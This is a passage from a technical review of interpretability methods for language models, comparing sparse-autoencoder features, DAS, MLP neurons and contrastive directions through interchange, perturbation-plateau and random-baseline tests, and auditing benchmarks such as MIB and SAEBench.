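Doing nothing would score 50%, which makes the results for cities look less impressive. For a city's country, SAE features did no better than that, and DAS scored only 7 or 8 points higher. Averaging over layers lowers these scores, since many layers may not hold the variable in a usable form. At the best layer in Gemma, DAS reached 67%, hidden dimensions 65% and SAE features 56%.

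For the answer variable, however, the best-layer score is uninformative. Swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer copies the output, so this baseline reaches 100%, compared with 94% for DAS on the science questions in Gemma. The position of the correct option is a fairer test, where the best-layer scores were 88 for DAS, 80 for hidden dimensions and 70 for SAE features.

Part of the SAEs' disadvantage may come from their inexact reconstruction of activations. Mueller and colleagues left the base prompt's reconstruction error in place during each swap, so any information about the variable in that error stayed unchanged.

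The "neurons" in the abstract of the MIB paper are hidden dimensions of the residual stream, so its claim that SAE features are no better than neurons does not apply to MLP neurons. The result also doesn't show that individual hidden dimensions represent concepts, since a mask can select many of them at once. Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with a trained relative of contrastive directions, but they did not test the difference in means, the simple version that most researchers use.

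Other unsupervised methods can do better than these SAEs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own local directions, and selects among these components with the same kind of mask. This method consistently outperformed the SAE and principal-component baselines on MIB's colour and city tasks, and was often competitive with supervised methods.

Another recent method does not need the algorithm's answers. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) have the researcher list the possible answers to each prompt and say how a swap should move the model between them. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four letters, and the rule is that the base prompt should take on the source's position. The method then uses the model's own probabilities for the listed answers as training targets, even on prompts the model gets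 wrong. They report that this matches supervised alignment on MIB with the same amount of data and training, without hand-picked pairs.

### The 2025 shared task

In late 2025, the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop opened MIB to outside teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from three teams with methods for finding circuits and one with methods for finding variables. The team looking for variables extended DAS by passing the features through a nonlinear function, and one version also used a small extra network during training. Both versions did much better than DAS on cities in Llama 3.1 8B.

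| Attribute | DAS | Nonlinear function only | With extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |

The simpler version scored 53 on addition in Llama, and DAS scored 54. The team did not submit a result for the other version in that setting.

A more flexible method may score higher because it learns the variable itself rather than finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about nonlinear methods, which recent work has shown can locate almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. Probes have the same problem, since a powerful enough classifier can memorise its task. The simpler version did as well as the larger one on cities, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues ask for more validation before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about Llama.

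### Circuits made of MLP neurons

MIB's variable tests do not settle how MLP neurons compare with SAE features. Arora and colleagues compared the two on a grammar task. They counted how many units of each kind Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

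They tested each circuit with two ablations. To measure faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the model's preference remained. To measure completeness, they did the opposite, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. Both scores have the same form:

score = (preference after the ablation − preference with all units ablated) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with all units ablated)

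A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model favors the right verb by 4 logits, and by 0.5 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3 ÷ 3.5, or 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, the circuit's completeness is 0.2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.06. Researchers need both scores because a model may have two mechanisms that do the same job. A circuit containing only one of them could be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the other would keep working when the first is ablated.

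Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues rank them by the attribution scores described earlier, which multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between paired sentences by its estimated effect on the preference. They estimate that effect with a method called RelP:

1. They treat the model's nonlinear operations as linear ones that give the same result on the sentence in question. For instance, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model has just computed.
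2. They work backwards through this simplified model, in a single pass, to find how much the preference changes per unit of each neuron's activation. Where the model multiplies two numbers, they halve the credit for each. With 2 × 3 = 6, each factor would otherwise get credit for the full 6, for a total of 12.
3. They average the resulting scores over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the highest-scoring neurons.

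They use the simplified model only to choose the neurons, then evaluate them in the original model on 40 sentence pairs that they didn't use for selection.

A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so this is a tiny share, even with a neuron counted once for every token where it matters. The circuit was about the same size as one built from features of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs.

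The attribution method made a large difference. An older method, integrated gradients, measures a neuron's effect at several points between its activations on the two prompts. With this method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP helped the neurons most, helped SAE features on MLP outputs slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. An earlier comparison could therefore have favored SAEs because of how researchers chose the neurons. The neurons also did well when chosen without paired sentences.

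The ablation results are good evidence that SAE features are not more compact than MLP neurons on this task, but they do not show that the neurons are as selective or as easy to interpret as the features. A neuron that helps with verbs may also have unrelated effects in other sentences, and the ablations measure only its effect on verbs. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task with fixed sentence patterns.

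A second experiment did examine what the neurons do. Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high attribution scores, they hand-picked 23 whose automatic labels seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Because the researchers chose both the neurons and the multipliers, these results show that some neurons have clear roles, not that most do.

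### When a swap uses a path the model does not

An interchange test can change a model's output as predicted even if the model does not normally use the direction being tested. Swapping activations along one direction combines part of one activation vector with the rest of another, and the result may be a vector that the model never produces on real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the output can then change through a path that is normally inactive.

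Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It stores x as the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries x to the output, because the first does not affect the output, even though it varies with x, and the second is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the stored vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's third number with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the source input.

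Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, also passes the test perfectly. The vectors differ by 4 on the first number, and the swap changes each of the first two numbers by half of this difference. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Yet neither of the two numbers it changes plays any part in the network's normal computation. The swap picks up the difference from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and changes the output through the second number, which normally never varies.

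Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom handed a ball to" with the name that appears only once, "Anna". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to it. The three researchers used DAS to train one direction among that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% means the preference disappeared, on average, and a higher score means it reversed.

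| What they swapped | Layer 8 MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components do not read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of that effect vanished without the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. This problem is likely in MLPs because an MLP projects its neurons down to a much smaller space. That space has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, so at least three quarters of the directions among the neurons have no effect on the output. The researchers consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

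Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs often produce variation that later layers ignore, so even a sound direction can have a part that those layers ignore. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

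Their main example uses the copying network. Everyone agrees that the direction for the third number is sound, but when they remove its unread part, the swap moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction would fail the test. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. If we scale it back to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because this network reads its stored vector along only one direction, and removing the unread part turns both directions into that one. The test therefore cannot distinguish them here. Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating its three numbers makes the two directions trade roles.

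The objection about accuracy is also incomplete. Several components of GPT-2 contribute to the signal, so one of them could matter without changing the final answer alone. For this reason, Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the shift in preference. Low accuracy also does not explain why one direction moved the preference by 46.7% when the whole MLP moved it the other way.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Suppose the output is 3 times one number plus 4 times another, and the source vector differs from the base vector by (1, 0). Swapping everything raises the output by 3. Swapping along the direction (2, 1) raises it by 4, and swapping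 along the perpendicular direction (−1, 2) lowers it by 1. The first direction has a larger effect than the full swap only because it leaves out the part that lowers the output. Training with the usual DAS objective favors such directions because it rewards a larger effect.

They tested this in open-weight models on the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On a movie review, DAS had about three times that effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead of making the expected answer as likely as possible. Earlier in the network, swapping the whole state had no detectable effect at 4,630 places. DAS had a detectable effect at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small.

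This changes how to interpret an earlier benchmark, CausalGym, in which DAS scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state on the median task. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code mixed up token positions in the base and source prompts, which mattered on 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the difference in means rose nearly to the level of the whole-state swap, and DAS still scored higher than the swap.

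DAS's lead in MIB is harder to dismiss because MIB's city task also requires half of the answers to stay the same, and a larger effect alone does not help with that. A larger effect can still raise accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS was significantly more accurate than the whole-state swap at about half of the places inside the network where its effect was larger. Comparing effect sizes also does not identify every misleading direction. In the copying network, the direction (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, and in GPT-2 the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as sound has a larger effect than that swap.

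The difference in means is less exposed to this problem, because a number that is the same on both sets of prompts contributes nothing to it. In the copying network, it is (4, 0, 4), which leaves out the inactive second number, and swapping along it gives the right output of 5. But it includes the first number, which the rest of the network doesn't use, so it does not isolate the part that determines the output. In real models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of swapping along the difference in means added up, inside the network, to 0.88 times those of the whole-state swap.

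## Perturbation tests of model sensitivity

In a perturbation test, the researcher pushes an activation vector slightly along some direction and measures how much the model's later activations change. The test doesn't require interpreting the change, so it needs no labelled texts, judge or expected answer. Detection, steering and interchange tests do need one of these when they start from a chosen concept, as they mostly do. Models damp small random changes to their activations, so a direction the model uses should produce a response at a smaller push than a random direction does.

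### Activation plateaus

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, showed that GPT-2 Small dampens small changes to real activations. They took the activation vector after the first layer, at the last token of a 10-token text, and turned it towards random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where small changes have little effect is called an activation plateau.

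In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's and measured how the model's output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2 0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate, which they interpret as two similar prompts sharing one stable region. Untrained models had no plateaus where the output hardly changed, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw the same pattern in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later work does find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the comparisons below, and nobody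 has explained the discrepancy.

Plateaus build up gradually from layer to layer, so researchers usually perturb an early layer and measure the effect near the end of the model. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter, with sharper boundaries, as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement increased. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference.

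One explanation is that a model that computes with overlapping features, known as superposition, needs some way to suppress the interference between them. Suppose later layers ignore any change of less than 5 in a feature's strength. In the 3,584-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, a random push of length 1 typically changes the component along any given direction by about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. The most affected of 16,000 features changes by only about four times as much, so a random push must reach a length of about 75 before any feature crosses the threshold, compared with 5 for a push along a feature's own direction.

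Plateaus may have other causes. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their first result may mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unnatural activations.

### Turning an activation vector

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. To separate the two, researchers turn the activation vector a by an angle α and keep its length:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

Here u is the part of the tested direction that is perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. If a is (10, 0) and u is (0, 1), rotating a by 30 degrees toward u gives (8.7, 5), which has length 10. Adding 5 units of u to a gives (10, 5), which has length 11.2.

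The researcher puts the turned vector back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far the activation vector at the second-to-last layer moves from its value in an undisturbed run. Repeating this at many angles gives a response curve. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a chosen threshold, and a smaller angle means a more sensitive direction.

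### Contrastive directions against SAE directions

In 2026, a preliminary study posted on an online research forum used this method to compare contrastive directions with SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. It covered three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each contrastive direction was the difference in mean activations between 30 matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. The researchers then took 10 held-out prompts from one class and turned their activations towards the other class.

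For the SAE directions, they used the decoder directions of the ten features most active on each held-out prompt. For the random directions, they subtracted the activations of one randomly chosen web text from those of another. They perturbed the activations at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs.

In every combination of model and contrast shown, the contrastive direction left the plateau at a much smaller angle than the SAE and random directions did. In most cases, the SAE directions behaved much like random ones. The researchers took this as evidence against the view that SAEs find the features a model computes with.

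They checked the result in several ways:

- They added the direction to the activation instead of turning the vector.
- They measured the change by cosine distance, and by how far the next-token probabilities moved, instead of by distance between activations.
- They pushed at layer 8, where the plateaus were weaker but the gap remained clear.
- They tried SAE features chosen at random, and features most active on the opposite class, with similar results.

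The researchers illustrate the first three checks only with English and Mandarin in Gemma, so those checks provide little evidence about the other contrasts. They also report that turning Qwen's activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and that this peak matched the peak of the response curve.

However, the comparison gives the contrastive directions an advantage. Turning an English activation towards Mandarin moves it towards a region where the model's real activations lie, and the work on plateaus suggests that this should carry it across a boundary. The two languages probably also differ in many features at once, such as script, vocabulary and word order. An SAE decoder direction represents one feature, and moving far along it may not lead to an activation the model would normally produce.

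The features were also not matched to the concepts. A feature that is highly active on an English prompt about the sun may represent sunrise or the start of a sentence, and it is already strongly present in the activation. Features active on Mandarin prompts are a fairer match, but they too may respond to the prompt's content rather than its language. A direct comparison would use labelled examples to choose the feature that best separates English from Mandarin, then push along its decoder direction.

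The study also tested only three broad contrasts, all at layer 2, which is very early. AxBench ran its steering tests at layers 20 and 31 of the same Gemma model. Differences in language or gender show up directly in the words of a prompt, so an early layer may represent them strongly before more abstract concepts form. The study included no MLP neurons, although a neuron also has a direction in the residual stream, given by its weights in the MLP block's second matrix.

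### The choice of random baseline

The finding that SAE directions resemble random ones depends on how the random directions are chosen. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey described an early experiment on a four-layer transformer that set an SAE feature's activation to zero or doubled it and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Changing features affected the predictions more than random changes of the same size. But Lindsey noted that isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, are a weak baseline.

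Isotropic random pushes are weak because real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose that in a 768-dimensional space the activations vary along only 77 dimensions, and later layers ignore the rest. An isotropic push of length 10 has a length of only about 3.2 within those 77 dimensions. A random push of the same length that follows the covariance of real activations lies almost entirely within them, so it has about three times as much effect without representing any concept. SAE directions have the same advantage because training fits them to real activations.

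Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a second problem, this one in the earlier GPT-2 experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that it took a smaller push to change the output when an activation was pushed towards another real activation than when it was pushed towards an artificial one. The direction of each push is the target activation minus the original, so the push also removes some of the original activation, and this removal itself has a large effect.

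Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations as the direction. They perturbed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens. With the new baseline, real activations had hardly more effect than artificial ones with the same covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions. Rotating an activation by a fixed angle reduces this problem, because its component along the original direction shrinks by the same factor whichever way it turns.

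SAE directions had a larger effect than isotropic random directions in every SAE tested. Their effect was larger or smaller than that of the covariance-matched baseline depending on the type of SAE and how many features were active per token. Features from sparser SAEs had a larger effect. In a blog version of the work, Daniel Lee (2024) points out that these features may simply lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most.

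The forum study's random directions were also differences between real activations, so its baseline was strong. Its SAE directions might well have beaten isotropic directions, as SAE directions did in GPT-2. The result is best read as showing that the SAE directions did not beat random directions with statistics similar to those of the model's own activations.

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) calculated how quickly GPT-2's prediction error changes as an activation begins to move, rather than the effect of a larger perturbation, and found a somewhat different result for activation differences. From layer 3 onwards, the error changed faster along differences between activations than along either isotropic or covariance-matched random directions.

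SAE features may also matter more in combination. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They pushed real activations of GPT-2 Small towards the artificial ones and recorded the push length at which the model's later activations changed fastest.

| Target of the push | Average length at the fastest change |
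|---|---|
| Activation from another text | 20.6 |
| SAE features matched for frequency and for the angles between them | 21.7 |
| SAE features matched for frequency only | 24.8 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 |

Targets built from well-chosen features therefore behaved almost like real activations. Part of the difference between the two SAE rows arises because the better-matched targets lay closer to the starting points. When Giglemiani and colleagues started from the artificial activations, the plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real ones. Even carefully matched SAE features therefore don't fully capture the structure of the model's activations.

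### Comparing a direction with mixtures

In a larger follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a model is more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures of that direction with another. They used contrastive directions for 33 concepts, including 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages, wealth, tense and honesty.

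Suppose that turning an activation 30 degrees towards either of two perpendicular directions breaks the plateau. If only the size of the push matters, turning it 30 degrees towards an equal mixture of the two also breaks the plateau. If the model has a separate threshold for each direction, the activation must turn further, because only part of the push lies along each one. The required turn reaches 45 degrees if the thresholds are fully independent.

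They summarise this with an exponent p, found by fitting

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions, φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α is the mixture's plateau-breaking angle. A value of 2 means that neither direction is special compared with their mixtures. A higher value means that the model favours the two pure directions. The response with p = 2 can have no more special directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot favour the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

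The table gives the average exponents in Gemma 2 9B at layer 2. The last column converts each exponent into the angle at which an equal mixture of directions would break a plateau, assuming each direction alone breaks it at 30 degrees.

| Directions | p (95% interval) | Angle for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 32.1° |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 31.4° |
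| Trained to have a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 31.1° |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 30.3° |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 30.2° |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 30.2° |

By this measure, SAE features differ from random directions, and their interval overlaps with the contrastive directions' interval. This weakens the forum study's conclusion without contradicting its measurements. The exponent is calculated after dividing each direction's angle by its own plateau-breaking angle, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the direction is. An SAE feature could need as large a push as a random direction and still have an exponent above 2. The two studies also chose features differently. The follow-up used the 33 most active across 10,000 web texts.

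The effect is small, about two degrees in the example, but was consistent for contrastive directions, whose average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models, several layers and different measures of the response. The follow-up tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 9B, with one SAE.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a small artificial network with known features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, the exponent was between 2.3 and 2.6, so the values in Gemma may come from directions that only approximate the model's features. The artificial network has two layers and an unusual nonlinear function, and the researchers place little weight on its exact numbers.

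In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponent found directions that had high exponents but did not otherwise behave like features. The researchers conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

### Influence without selectivity

A strong response to a small push along a direction is good evidence that the direction influences what later layers compute. But the measured distance adds up changes of every kind. The flawed sentiment direction in the earlier reviews example also encoded exclamation marks. If later layers react strongly to exclamation marks, that direction could break the plateau sooner than a pure sentiment direction would, and so score better because of the confound.

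SAE features have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined how interventions on individual features change a model's output. Few features moved the output along a single direction. Even when the effects had a clear structure, they usually spread over several directions.

Large pushes can also produce recognisable effects by accident. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features behind a model's personas, pushed along 50 random directions at each of three layers, using strengths taken from the peak activations of real features. Depending on the layer, between 40% and 72% of the random directions passed the study's filter for effects. Some changed the tone of the text to "melancholic" or "atmospheric", and others introduced concepts such as "burdens". None produced the effects on the model's assistant persona that the study had found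 for particular SAE features. Evidence that a direction represents a given concept therefore has to come from the kind of change it produces, because the size of the change alone does not distinguish that concept from everything else that affects the output.

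## Tests with known answers and random baselines

None of the tests so far compares a method's results with the features a model really has, because training doesn't record which concepts the weights encode and nobody has a list of them. A researcher who finds an SAE feature for Arabic script can check that it is active on Arabic text and that steering with it changes the output, but cannot look up whether the model represents Arabic script that way. Detection accuracy, label scores and steering scores are therefore indirect measures, and researchers can check them in two ways. They can generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves, so they know the right answers in advance. They can also run the same test on something that cannot have found the model's features, such as a dictionary of random directions. If the random version scores almost as well, a high score on that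 test is weak evidence that a method has found the model's features.

### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both approaches. For the test with known answers, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody can do for a real model. They then found the decoder direction closest to each true feature, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for a match.

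In the more realistic version, some features are active on 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK SAEs found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common ones. This helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct the activations well, because at these frequencies the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity.

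Frequency is only part of the explanation. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE found 3 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

The test is harsh in that it packs so many random directions into so few dimensions that each has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and less crowded data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Many features form hierarchies, as if "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is, and some tend to occur together.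 The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer features than the models do.

To score an SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each of its features to the most similar true feature and calculate F1 for detecting it. The best SAEs, which had the Matryoshka design, averaged about 0.88. Logistic probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common true features averaged 0.974. The two averages cover somewhat different lists of features, but the gap is in line with the detection tests on real models. Every feature in the data is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' weaknesses here cannot come from concepts that models don't represent as directions, as some researchers have suggested for SAEs in general.

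They also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next. These SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and the match got worse. Real models may have structure that nobody has thought to put into artificial data, so an SAE that does well on this test could fail on a language model.

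### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move during training, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction cannot fall below 0.8.
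- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change. A random projection therefore determines what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features per token. Probing accuracy is for the single best feature, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing is the RAVEL score described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1.

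| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary of their results, frozen baselines score 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 on probing, against 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that test, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three tests.

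The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically reaches about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any decoder direction is practically zero, but that calculation is for a perfect match, not a partial one. A stricter limit of 0.95 leaves a free component of only 0.31. Under that limit, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so much of each score remains even when the directions can hardly move.

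Changing nothing scores about 0.5 on causal editing, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is far below the trained SAE's 0.72. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and most of the frozen ones about 0.49. The small gap there mainly shows that editing with trained SAEs hardly worked.

The probing result is more worrying for SAEs. Even a random encoder reached 0.64, probably because some of its 73,728 features match a concept by chance. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the two are equal. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves,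 and recommend training all three baselines whenever someone proposes a new design.

### SAEs trained on random models

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector, so there was no consistent pattern to find.

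Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the labels. For the larger models, the labels scored about as well on random versions as on trained ones, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores separated trained from random models, but their models had only one layer.

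A probable reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active on a single word, which is easy to label correctly. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if all of it falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as features came to respond to more varied words, but stayed low in the random models. A high label score therefore shows that the label describes the feature, but not that the model learned anything in training.

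Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia 1B. Labels scored only slightly better for the trained model than for the random one, but probes on SAE features scored much better for the trained model. Part of that gap comes from the model itself, because a probe on the raw activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

They also compared labels for Gemma Scope features with labels for MLP neurons, principal components and residual stream dimensions, and the SAE features scored much higher. This is one of the few direct comparisons between SAE features and MLP neurons. It is good evidence that SAE features are easier to describe but, given the results on random models, not that the language model relies on them more.

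### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench includes two tests of whether an SAE isolates a concept in a few features. The first is spurious correlation removal. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researcher finds the n SAE features most closely linked to gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

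score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing the features raises accuracy from 65% to 80%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation does not need a biased data set. The researcher trains one probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, then sets to zero the n features that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's loss in accuracy minus the average loss of the others. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the score is 0.16.

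In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked these and four other SAEBench tests. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
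| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

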